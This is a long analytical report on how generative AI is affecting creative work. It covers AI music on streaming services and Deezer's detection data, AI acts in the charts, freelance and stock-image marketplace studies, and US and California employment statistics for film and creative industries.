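Streaming services are adding AI labels to music released under artists' names. In March 2026, Apple Music began asking record labels and distributors to flag AI use, and Spotify added AI credits in April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. Spotify also introduced a verification badge that profiles of AI personas can't get. Soundtracks in corporate videos have no credits page where such labels could appear.

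Fans' objections also give much weaker protection to the people who work on the singer's records. In the 2026 Deezer survey, 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45% found it acceptable for that artist to use AI to produce, mix or master. Friedrichsen and her colleagues write in ProMarket that the European Union's AI Act doesn't require a label on AI-generated lyrics or backing as long as a person keeps final oversight, so fans may never find out.

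### What people play

Blind tests suggest that AI music should do well with listeners who don't know it is AI-generated. Deezer has the best public record of whether it does, because since the start of 2025 its software has detected fully AI-generated tracks as they are uploaded. The last column of this table is calculated. In November 2025, for example, Deezer received 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which was 34% of uploads, so total uploads were about 147,000 a day, of which 97,000 were not fully AI-generated.

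| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads | All other uploads per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| November 2025 | about 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| Spring 2026 | about 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | not enough data |

AI uploads rose roughly ninefold in 21 months while other uploads hardly changed, so AI tracks have added to what musicians release rather than replaced it. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that AI tracks first made up more than half of uploads in July 2026, when Deezer also announced plans to delete tracks that it links to fraud or that nobody has played for months.

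Fully AI-generated music drew about 0.5% of Deezer's streams in November 2025 and now draws between 1% and 3%, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. If the same proportion holds this year, real people's plays of AI music make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on the fake plays it detects, so human musicians would still receive more than 99.5% of the money under the royalty formula.

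That figure may understate how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so its users mostly hear them by searching for them or following a link. Services that recommend them may have a higher share. The 85% is also an upper limit, so the real audience could be larger.

Fraud explains why people upload so much music that nobody wants. Friedrichsen and her colleagues note that a million songs with one stream each earn as much as one song with a million. Fraudsters used to upload a few tracks and have bots play them repeatedly, which was easy to spot. McEvoy (2025) explains in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* that they can now generate huge numbers of songs and play each one only a few thousand times. He cites Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician who allegedly collected more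 than $10 million this way with hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. Deezer's countermeasures include paying a much lower rate once a single user passes 1,000 streams.

Fraudsters can also make money from a famous name, which gives them a reason to target headline artists first. An unknown stock composer has little to fear from impersonators, because nobody searches for his name. By March 2026, Sony Music had asked streaming services to take down more than 135,000 songs in which fraudsters used generative AI to impersonate its artists, according to Music Business Worldwide. Fraudsters target lesser-known artists too, and the folk musician Murphy Campbell found AI-cloned covers of her songs on her own Spotify profile.

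### What the detector misses

Deezer's software looks for traces in the sound, which the company calls signatures, that distinguish generated audio from recordings. It is designed to recognise the most widely used generators, such as Suno and Udio, and Deezer can add others once it has examples of their output. The company has also worked on detecting music from generators for which it has no examples. Academic researchers also need large collections of examples. *The AI Music Arms Race* (2025), a study of detection, assembled 30,000 full tracks, more than 1,770 hours of audio.

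Deezer says it filters out 99.9% of AI-made music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). The company can only check this figure against tracks it already knows to be AI-generated, so it can't rule out that others are getting through.

Tracks that people make with some help from AI are a bigger gap. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that these remain harder to detect, and the filter that Deezer plans to launch in December won't cover them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). The claim about routine work needs evidence from these tracks. When AI replaces the session players on a named artist's song, Deezer's count may well treat the song as human-made.

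Many listeners don't know that their playlists contain AI-generated music. In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists had no fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer then checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined in October and found that nearly 57% already had at least one. If the two groups were the same people, at least 31% of them would be wrong about their own playlists (74 + 57 − 100).

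However, the 74% comes from about 6,700 survey respondents in eight countries, while the 57% covers only new subscribers who moved to Deezer from other services. People who transfer a library may have more saved music than average, and one AI track among thousands is enough for them to be counted. The Deezer figure still shows that AI music reaches many people on services that don't screen it out, even if each of them plays very little of it.

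Upload counts don't measure how much work people have lost because, like Suno's subscriber numbers, they don't separate songs that replaced a paid commission from songs that nobody would have commissioned. They also leave out most music for radio advertisements, videos, games and telephone menus, which is never released on streaming services. The steady 90,000 or so other uploads a day are weak evidence of how musicians are doing, because releasing a song costs almost nothing and a composer whose income from stock music has collapsed might well release more songs.

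### AI acts in the charts

A few AI acts have found large audiences, which is the best evidence against the idea that headline roles will be automated last. An early example, the Velvet Sundown, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025 before its operators confirmed that the music was AI-generated. In mid-November that year, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust reached number one on the US country digital song chart, and DW reports that AI had produced everything from the instruments to the singer's image. Breaking Rust also entered the Emerging Artists chart at number nine, according to KOTA's *Music industry fends off flood of AI music ‘stealing’ the charts* (2026). Digital song charts rank paid downloads, which few people still buy, so topping one takes far fewer fans than having a streaming hit.

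Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the words for Xania Monet, an AI singer. Jones uses Suno to turn them into R&B songs, and Monet has signed a multimillion-dollar deal with Hallwood Media, Michigan Public reports. AI does the singing and most of the production. Whether it displaced anyone depends on what Jones would have done without it, and she might have just kept writing poems.

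"Rubberz", a song by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin that was apparently made with AI, reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, in 2026. Fenix and his producer, Purps On The Beat, denied using AI to generate it. Another producer, Medasin, then showed that he could easily reproduce the song's vocal style with a generator called Treblo, formerly Sonauto, and noticed "Sonauto" in one of the song's audio file names. When Treblo released a detector for its own output, Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) reported that the detector rated the song "Very likely Treblo". Treblo says the detector's false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the company's co-founder said that someone appeared to have used its model. Apple's and Spotify's AI labels depend on record companies and distributors disclosing AI use,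 so a song like this could easily go unlabelled.

The biggest success so far is "The Adult I Dreamed Of" by the South Korean act MEOMURU. On 13 November 2026, it became the first AI-generated song to reach number one on the Top 100 of Melon, South Korea's largest music streaming service, and it stayed there for more than a week. The producers Lee Yong-seok and Choi Seong-hyeok planned and edited the song, people wrote the lyrics, and Suno supplied the voice, according to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026). By the end of the month, the act had also won its first music show, according to The Korea Daily's *AI musician Meomure* (2026).

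Lee and Choi, who had previously worked on songs for singers such as Hwang Chi-yeul and Gilgu Bonggu, reached number one with MEOMURU without a singer. AI replaced the singer while the people audiences rarely notice kept their work, which is the reverse of the expected order. The act disclosed its AI vocals in the album description, but this evidently didn't put off enough listeners to keep the song from number one. Many of them may never have read the description, since the song spread as background music for short videos.

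Such hits are still very rare. Deezer detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, but only a handful of AI acts are known to have reached a major chart. "Rubberz" suggests that others could have charted without anyone noticing.

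## Freelance and image marketplaces before and after the tools arrived

Records from online marketplaces come closer than streaming records to showing whether clients have stopped hiring people, because they cover the jobs clients post, the money freelancers earn and the pictures customers license. Several groups of economists have used them to study what happened when ChatGPT and the first good image generators arrived in 2022. Most of their data end in 2023, so the results are dated, and they cover writing, coding and pictures much better than sound.

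### Separating the tools from everything else

The amount of work on a freelance platform changes for many reasons, such as recessions, holidays and competition from other platforms. To separate a new tool's effect from these, economists usually use a method called difference-in-differences. They take a group of jobs the tool affects and a similar group it doesn't, measure how much the amount of work in each changes after the tool's release, and treat the difference between the two changes as the tool's effect.

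Suppose a platform's weekly job posts change like this after an image generator comes out (the figures are invented):

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo design | 1,000 | 720 | −28% |
| Event photography | 500 | 450 | −10% |

Logo jobs fell 28%, from 1,000 to 720, after the generator arrived. Photography jobs at live events, which a generator can't do, fell 10% as well, so logo jobs would probably have fallen 10% without the generator, to 900. The estimated effect of the generator is therefore the drop from 900 to 720, a 20% loss rather than the full 28%.

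This estimate assumes that logo and photography jobs would otherwise have moved in parallel and that the generator did not affect photography jobs. Researchers check whether the two moved in parallel before the event, which supports the first assumption but doesn't prove that they would have continued to. The estimated effect on logo jobs will be too small if the generator also replaced some photography jobs, because the comparison group falls too, and too large if logo clients spent their savings on photographers.

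### What happened to writing, coding and image work

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, collected the job posts on a large, unnamed freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023. They grouped the posts by the skills clients asked for and analysed about 1.2 million of them in eight types of job. They classed writing, engineering and software development as "automation-prone" and compared them with a "manual-intensive" group of data entry, video services and audio services.

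In the eight months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts for automation-prone work fell by 21% relative to the comparison group. Writing posts fell by 30%, software posts by 21% and engineering posts by 10%. Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to the same group in the year after image generators began to be released in July 2022. Press accounts sometimes give other numbers. Zhu's own article for Imperial College London puts the fall in image work at 13%, which matches the paper's estimate for the months before ChatGPT came out.

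The 21% estimate depends on the method. Two other versions gave about 16%, and a comparison with jobs that need somebody on site gave about 31%. Writing lost the most in every version, though, and the researchers found no significant effect when they reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier.

Clients who stayed on the platform offered about 6% more for automation-prone jobs, and each of these jobs attracted about 9% more bids. Zhu suspects that AI replaced the simpler, shorter jobs and left the more complex ones, which pay better. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, also found more competition for the remaining jobs. The number of jobs dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, while the number of freelancers looking for work fell later and by less.

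Teutloff and colleagues (2025) studied about 3 million posts on a major platform from January 2021 to September 2023, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Total demand kept growing, but demand for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend, with the sharpest fall in short jobs. That fits the cost model in which AI takes over work more easily when a person has to check it only once, at the end. Jingles and 30-second voice-overs are short jobs too, but the drop in short writing jobs is only indirect evidence about them.

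### Why these results can't measure losses in music and voice

The comparison group in the study by Demirci and colleagues included the kind of work that the claim about routine production concerns. The most common skill tags in its audio category included "Voice Over", "Voice Talent", "Music" and "Sound Design". This choice was sensible at the time because the researchers were studying a text generator and image generators, and few people were searching online for ways to use ChatGPT in audio work. Software that could generate a whole song with vocals was not yet widely available when their data ended.

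The choice matters because of how the method works. This table gives the average number of posts per country and week, on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used:

| Type of job | Group | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Affected | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 |
| Software, apps and websites | Affected | 3.59 | 3.23 | −0.36 |
| Engineering | Affected | 1.10 | 0.86 | −0.24 |
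| Data entry | Comparison | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 |
| Video services | Comparison | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 |
| Audio services | Comparison | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 |

The affected job types fell by 0.36 on average and the comparison types by 0.13. The difference of 0.23 corresponds to the 21% fall. These averages weight each job type equally, so audio makes up a third of the comparison despite accounting for less than 1% of the platform's posts.

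If AI had also taken enough audio work, such as voice acting, to lower that row by a further 0.30, the average fall in the comparison group would have been 0.23. The gap would have shrunk to about 0.14, and the estimated loss in writing and coding would have been 13% instead of 21%, even though writers and programmers had lost just as many jobs.

By mid-2023, posts for voice and music work on this platform had dipped only slightly, and their share of all posts had risen from 0.90% to 1.07%, while writing work was shrinking. The most likely reason for the difference is that good text generators reached the public before good song generators did, so it doesn't suggest that clients care more about music than about writing.

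A search found no similar studies of voice-over, commissioned music or stock music catalogues, though some may exist. Such a study would also be harder to do now, because measuring the effect of synthetic voices requires a comparison group that AI has barely affected, and by 2026 few kinds of remote work qualify. On-site jobs such as live sound engineering might work, but demand for them depends on concerts and festivals and may not rise and fall with demand for e-learning narration.

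### Experience didn't protect freelancers

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, tracked individual workers instead of job posts, using the work histories of about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, up to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less on the platform than freelancers in less affected occupations. After the release of image generators, designers and artists got 2.1% fewer jobs and also earned 5.2% less. Hui and colleagues left audio and video editing out of the affected group, so the study can't measure losses in sound work either.

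These falls are much smaller than 21%, partly because the two studies count different things. Demirci and colleagues counted the jobs on offer, while Hui and colleagues tracked people who still had an active profile in April 2023, which leaves out anyone who had already closed their account. The 2% probably also understates what happened to those who stayed, because a typical freelancer started a job only once every two or three months, and the formula behind the percentage works badly when most months contain no jobs. The chance of getting any work in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which Hui and colleagues describe as a drop of roughly 10%.

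They then tested whether a strong record protected freelancers, using past jobs, past earnings, the skill level of earlier work, hourly rates, clients' ratings and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. None of these reduced the loss. Writers and editors with the badge lost about 4.1% of their monthly jobs, compared with about 1.7% for those without it. In both writing and design, people who had earned more in the past lost more work. Some of the other differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the badge made no clear difference for designers.

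One explanation, from Brookings, is that AI lets less experienced freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra for a good reputation. Experienced freelancers also kept their prices fairly steady while a cheap alternative appeared. Another possible reason is that freelancers who are rarely hired have few jobs to lose. The evidence that experience gave no protection is therefore stronger than the evidence that experts suffered most, which Hui and colleagues call only suggestive.

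This doesn't really contradict the idea that headline roles will be automated last, because a good reputation on Upwork doesn't make a freelancer famous. About a third of the freelancers in the sample had the Top Rated badge, but the reader of a product description never learns who wrote it. In music, their closest equivalents are skilled session players, whom the public doesn't know either.

### The leaked image generator

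On 3 October 2022, the American company behind NovelAI launched a generator for anime-style pictures. Three days later, hackers released the model, and anyone with a suitable computer could run it for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, treated the leak as a natural experiment because neither artists nor customers could have prepared for it. They studied 197,068 orders placed from January 2022 to February 2023 on Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where customers commission artists. They compared full-body character drawings, which the leaked model did well, with wallpapers, which they thought it was unlikely to do well.

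One paper reports that the average price of character drawings fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. These figures can't all be right, because revenue is price multiplied by the number of orders, and 0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80, a 20% fall. The paper reads changes on a logarithmic scale as if they were percentages. Converted properly, its estimates are a 47% fall in price, a 235% rise in orders and a 76% rise in revenue. Its conclusion that a cheaper product brought in more money still holds, and the increase is larger than it reported.

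Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders. Commercial orders, which carry the right to use the picture in business, changed much less in price and number. Part of the fall in the average price therefore comes from the change in the mix of orders, since many more small orders lower the average even if a game studio pays its usual artist the same as before. The prices are also the lowest figure in the range each client offered, which may differ from what the client paid.

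Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of completed orders afterwards. Zhang and her colleagues take this as evidence that newcomers using AI didn't push out established artists. But the data stop less than five months after the leak, which gave newcomers little time to build a reputation. And because the study compares one affected category with only one other, anything else that made character drawings popular that autumn, such as a hit game, would look like an effect of the leak.

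*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (2026) reports gloomier results for the same generator on Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post illustrations and comics. Kim, Jin and Lee compared illustrators with comic artists because the generator couldn't reliably keep characters looking the same in every panel, as comics require. By November 2022, AI had produced about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics.

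After the launch, illustrators who didn't use AI posted 10.1% fewer works relative to the comic artists. Uploads fell 14.3% for those who linked to a commercial site, such as one selling subscriptions to their work. Their new illustrations also got fewer bookmarks. Uploads fell more for artists who drew characters that AI users favoured, such as those from Pokémon.

The two results can both be true because uploads don't measure income. An artist with plenty of paid work might post less for free. But the loss of bookmarks suggests that some illustrators were also losing their audience, which is how they find paying customers on Pixiv.

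The boom on Mihuashi probably would not repeat in stock music. Lower prices can bring in new buyers, and many people might like a custom song for a birthday or a podcast, as they wanted a drawing of a favourite character. But stock music customers are mostly businesses, and commercial orders on Mihuashi grew far less.

The established artists kept the work because customers still needed them. Zhang and her colleagues suggest that the 2022 generator couldn't make the small changes customers asked for, so an artist had to make them. Suno's current model can make many such changes on request. If customers can make these changes themselves, a rise in demand for custom music could mostly benefit the company that sells the generator.

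### Stock images, the closest parallel to stock music

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest marketplaces for stock images. Much like subscribers to a stock music catalogue, its customers pay by the month and search by keyword for pictures to use in articles or advertising. The maker receives 33% of the net price of each licence.

In December 2022, the marketplace began accepting AI-generated images if their makers labelled them. For legal reasons, it did not accept AI-generated images of real brands, which gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. They compared generic keywords such as "tennis ball" with brand keywords such as "Starbucks". The 1,841 keywords covered almost 3.3 million images.

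Their estimates have changed considerably between versions. The 2025 paper has total sales rising by 39% and the number of active artists who don't use AI falling by 23%. Newer figures come from the abstract of Goldberg's May 2026 talk, in the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026). Total sales rose by 82%, while sales of images made without AI fell by 28%. The number of active artists working without AI fell by 29%, and they produced 15% fewer images. Revisions this large are a reason not to rely on any single figure, but in both versions total sales rose and the number of active artists working without AI fell.

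Every image on the platform cost the same, so these buyers didn't choose AI images to save money. Under the buyer's rule from the economic theory, they must have thought the generated pictures at least as useful as the alternatives. They also bought them although the marketplace labelled AI images, which supports the idea that labels do little to protect people who make background material. The listening experiments couldn't test that idea. A stock composer could lose a quarter of her sales in the same way, without any catalogue cutting its prices.

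Human artists' losses varied by subject. They were smaller for pictures of people, possibly because the marketplace requires a signed release from anyone whose likeness appears. AI replaced human work most completely in small niches, where few artists had been supplying pictures. Niche music might be different, since a generator trained on few examples of a regional style may imitate it badly.

Goldberg and Lam couldn't see individual sales, only whether an image had ever sold, and 73% of images never had. Artists who gave up on ordinary subjects may have moved to photographing brands, which would raise the comparison group's numbers and make the losses look larger. But the study could also miss some of the displacement, because customers who cancelled their subscriptions to generate their own pictures don't appear as buyers of AI images.

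The result might not carry over fully to music. A customer can judge thirty pictures at a glance but has to listen to thirty tracks one by one, so adding many generated tracks could make a catalogue harder to use and drive customers away. A catalogue can also refuse AI tracks, in which case its composers compete only with generators outside it. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business presents the findings as a glimpse of the future for music, novels and films, but Goldberg and Lam have no data on any of these.

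### How freelancers describe the market now

Newer evidence comes mostly from interviews, which can show how prices fall but not how often they do. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 did both. Eleven of the 16 thought it was mainly replacing other people, such as beginners, people who did basic tasks, or people in other fields.

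One freelancer said his community used to have an informal rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, but people were now charging $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers and template services as well as AI. Another freelancer said that clients who offered her less money would explain, "I can do this with AI, too." This bargaining tactic can work even if the client doesn't use AI or is wrong about what it can do. A count of job posts wouldn't show the effect, since the job still exists at a lower price.

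Hasan calls this an "adoption bind", in which each freelancer uses AI to keep up while competitors and clients with the same tools push down the price of the work. None of the 30 participants said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices, so that link is Hasan's interpretation. The sample was also small, and 25 of the participants were students. One, who did voice-over work alongside digital marketing, said AI felt like "a big problem" because it did slow tasks quickly, but one interview is weak evidence about the voice market.

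Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20, in writing, virtual assistance, transcription and software. They reported tougher competition and changes in how they did their tasks. Latif also modelled AI's potential effect on the work and found that time saved on unpaid tasks could partly make up for lost pay. Freelancers spend many hours on these tasks, so a tool can help them even if it doesn't help with the paid work. It is unclear how much this would help voice actors, who spend much of their unpaid time on auditions, because clients hold auditions to hear the actor's own voice.

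Other jobs survive but change. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) draws on continuing interviews with freelancers who say that clients now generate a first version themselves, then hire someone to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. The position paper gives no figures for how common this is, but translation changed in the same way earlier. Translators increasingly correct machine drafts at lower rates, although fixing a fluent but wrong sentence can take more care than translating it from scratch.

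Rajpal expects the correction work to disappear too as the tools improve, and worries that people who spend their days on it will have lost practice at the original craft by then. Dubbing already includes translation, so it could easily go the same way. A client might ask a narrator to re-record only the three sentences that a synthetic voice mispronounced. She would still have to set up her microphone and match the sound of the rest, but the client would want to pay only for the three sentences.

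## What employment and earnings statistics show

Marketplace records cover the freelancers on one platform, while official statistics cover a whole country's workers and run to 2024 or later. Using official statistics for the United States, one economist finds no clear harm to artists' pay, and another counts more than 200,000 lost jobs in creative industries. Both can be right because they count different people. Neither economist can separate out the people who write jingles or narrate training courses.

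### Pay and hours in artistic occupations

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) uses two government datasets and a series of polls to track American artists from 2017 to 2024. Employers' reports to the Bureau of Labor Statistics give wages and job numbers by occupation, but only for people on a payroll. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey goes to households, so it also covers the self-employed. The Gallup Panel, which surveys the same group of people repeatedly, has data from 2023 to 2025 on how people use AI at work.

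Makridis then compared pay in artistic occupations that had high exposure scores, such as composers, to pay in low-scoring ones, such as dancers. This is a form of difference-in-differences that uses a scale of exposure rather than two separate groups. If generative AI had cut the value of artists' work, pay in the high-scoring occupations should have fallen behind after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

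The estimated effects of generative AI on artists' earnings are close to zero, and slightly positive in some versions of the analysis. In the household survey, artists in more exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but some of that gain faded in 2024. The effect on employment is less clear, since some versions show the more exposed occupations adding fewer jobs in 2023 and others don't.

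An estimate near zero does not rule out a real loss. Makridis says in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* that the "standard errors were high", so chance could have moved the results substantially. For example, a hypothetical estimated gain of 1% with a standard error of 4 percentage points is compatible with anything from a 7% loss to a 9% gain.

Hours changed more than pay did. Artists in occupations more exposed to AI began working longer hours in 2022 and were still doing so in 2024. AI probably didn't start this, because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022. Longer hours don't necessarily make artists better off, since a self-employed composer who works 5% more hours for the same yearly income earns nearly 5% less per hour.

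In the Gallup data, about one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with about one in five workers overall. The artists used it mostly to come up with ideas at the start of a project and for small tasks such as pulling information together. These uses look like augmentation, but Gallup asked people about their own use of AI, and a composer who has never used Suno can still lose a commission because an advertising agency uses it.

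The comparison between occupations has its own problems. Actors have a low exposure score, and many lost months of work to their 2023 strike, which would make more exposed artists look better off. Dancers and stage actors were also returning to work after the pandemic, which would have the opposite effect. Makridis cautions that the research covers the early days of the technology. Song generators had been widely available for about a year when his data ended, and the exposure scores hardly take them into account because they measure exposure to language models.

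### The loss of 200,000 creative jobs

*AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) counts jobs by industry rather than occupation. American creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, including about 50,000 in the past year. Politano finds similar losses only in the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Film and sound recording account for nearly half of the losses and publishing for more than 70,000, while employment in live, in-person entertainment has grown.

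Politano considers this contrast perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence, since every part of the digital arts is losing jobs and AI can't put on a concert. But social media would produce the same contrast by drawing viewers away from television without reducing concert audiences. Live venues were also still recovering from the pandemic at the start of the four-year period he examines.

Politano also lists social media, mergers and the move of production abroad as causes of the job losses. He thinks the exact number of jobs lost to AI is extremely difficult to prove, partly because media companies keep quiet about using it for fear of a public backlash and to protect their copyrights. Wilkins (2026) uses Politano's figures less carefully, blaming AI in the headline *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* for losses that Politano leaves partly unexplained.

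Of the industries Politano discusses, graphic design provides the strongest evidence that AI contributed to job losses. Its employment had been stable before the recent downturn, and the Hollywood strikes can't explain much of its decline. Image generators can do graphic design work, and design jobs on freelance marketplaces fell at about the same time. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades, so their recent losses are little evidence about AI.

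*AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) compares payroll employment in film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting with that in all other American industries. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, employment fell by an average of 6.0% in the copyright industries and rose by 3.9% in the others, a gap of 9.9 percentage points. Employment in the two groups had moved in parallel before the end of 2022.

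They don't conclude that AI caused the gap, and the timing is a good reason for caution. Film production jobs in the United States peaked in October 2022, one month before ChatGPT's release. A comparison that starts in late 2022 therefore captures the end of a boom in streaming shows as well as any effect of AI.

Palmedo and her or his co-writers' other result hints at who might lose first.

Film and sound recording employed fewer workers without any college education in cities with more job advertisements asking for AI skills, and this link grew stronger after 2022. However, the advertisements cover the whole information sector, so many may come from software firms unrelated to film. Lacking a college education is also a poor indicator of doing routine work.

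### What happened to film jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) gives monthly figures for American film and video production, the largest source of the losses, so the timing of the losses there can be checked.

| Month | Jobs | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 244,800 | Before the pandemic |
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak |
| January 2023 | 233,400 | Six weeks after ChatGPT's release |
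| April 2023 | 251,800 | Last month before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | After the strikes |
| November 2024 | 196,800 | |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | Preliminary figure |

The industry lost 103,900 jobs, or 36%, between the peak and February 2026. More than half of those losses, 55,700 jobs, came by January 2023, far too soon for studios to have replaced that many people with AI. Some of the jobs came back that spring, before the strikes. Measured from February 2020, the fall is 24%.

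Nearly nine-tenths of the fall in production jobs had happened by November 2024. Generative AI tools improved greatly over the next 15 months, yet production lost only another 11,600 jobs. If AI were the main cause, the losses should have sped up. They may be speeding up now, since Politano finds that losses across the creative industries have accelerated in recent months.

Los Angeles has done worse than the country as a whole at keeping film work. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports that the county's film and television industry had 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025, 36.3% below its 2022 peak and 21.3% below 2019. Production of cinema films there fell 52% between 2019 and 2025. A county study attributes more than three-quarters of this decline to lost market share, meaning that the films were made elsewhere and employed crews there.

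Whether streaming production grew or shrank depends on the starting year. American companies made 260 streaming series in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025. Los Angeles County's share fell from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025, but its output rose from about 90 series to about 98. Workers who joined during the boom lost their jobs even though the county was making slightly more series than before the boom.

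The amount of filming gives another rough test of AI's effect on jobs. The Washington Times (2026) reports that shoot days in Los Angeles fell from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025, a drop of 46%. Jobs fell by about 36%. If AI had let producers use much smaller crews, jobs should have fallen faster than filming. The comparison is inexact because the job count includes editors and office staff, who don't work on location.

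Reporters give several other reasons for the decline. Masunaga of the *Los Angeles Times* lists production moving to other states and countries, the pandemic, the 2023 strikes and studio spending cuts. *Variety* adds high labour costs and more generous subsidies elsewhere, and notes that these trends go back 20 or 30 years. Fuster (2026) reports in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* that production spending has also fallen internationally, so not all the work has moved elsewhere. The Los Angeles County Department of Economic Opportunity estimates that Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery also puts nearly 2,500 local jobs at risk.

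### California's most exposed jobs

Payroll jobs in California's creative economy fell from 848,000 in late 2022 to about 734,000 in 2025. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a report from a Los Angeles art school, concludes that AI isn't responsible for the losses.

The report uses a shift-share analysis to split this loss into the parts due to the national economy, the industry and the state. Suppose a state has 100,000 film jobs. Over three years, total American employment grows 5%, American film employment falls 15% and the state's film employment falls 25%.

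| Part | Calculation | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| National economy | 100,000 × 5% | +5,000 |
| Industry | 100,000 × (−15% − 5%) | −20,000 |
| State | 100,000 × (−25% + 15%) | −10,000 |
| Total | | −25,000 |

Otis College attributes half of California's job loss to industry trends and the other half, 57,000 jobs, to conditions in the state, such as high living costs. The sector figures don't add up to 57,000. The largest state-specific loss in any of the nine sectors is 4,500, so together they could total at most 40,500.

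The method also can't rule out AI as a cause of job losses. If AI had eliminated film jobs at the same rate in every state, those losses would appear in the industry row, mixed in with losses from strikes and streaming cuts. Otis College checked whether California had fallen furthest behind the country in the sectors most exposed to AI and found that it hadn't, but that test would also miss an effect that was the same everywhere.

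Data on occupations provide better evidence. Using three measures of exposure to AI, Otis College found that the most exposed quarter of creative jobs had grown faster than jobs in the rest of the state's economy. Writers, artists and software developers gained jobs after ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers lost them. If AI were widely replacing workers, the more exposed occupations should have done worse than the less exposed ones.

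Software developers may account for much of that growth, since technology makes up a quarter of California's creative employment. It is also unclear which workers the figures cover, because the main text describes them as Californian but the methods section describes national occupation data from a household survey.

Otis College's researchers also interviewed more than 20 people in film post-production, animation and software, none of whom said AI had replaced an entire role. AI did well at tasks whose results anyone could check, such as removing a stunt wire from a shot, logging footage or changing the length of a piece of music. Adjusting music to fit a scene is routine work, so this is a small piece of evidence for the claim, although the researchers interviewed no composers or voice actors.

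The owner of a visual effects company said the cost of having 15 artists fix AI output on one television production wiped out the savings from using AI. But a video editor said there was no longer a budget for an assistant, because managers had heard about "all these great tools". If the editor would otherwise have had an assistant, AI eliminated a job there, even though it couldn't do everything the assistant did. Another editor hid their use of AI for fear of seeming expendable, so polls like Gallup's may understate how many artists use it.

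### Which explanation fits

The various causes should leave different traces in the statistics. The bottom row of this table gives the actual results.

| Explanation | Industries | Occupations | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces creative workers on a large scale | Digital media shrink, live entertainment doesn't | The most exposed do worst | Loses about as much as other places |
| Studios spend less and film elsewhere | Film shrinks far more than other media | Film workers lose jobs whatever their exposure | Loses far more than other places |
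| Audiences move to social media | Digital media shrink, live entertainment doesn't | Workers in traditional media lose jobs whatever their exposure | Loses somewhat more, as a centre of traditional media |
| AI mostly helps creative workers | Little change | The most exposed gain work or pay | Little change |
| Actual results | Film shrinks most, other digital media shrink too, live entertainment grows | No clear gap in pay, mixed results for jobs | Loses far more than other places |

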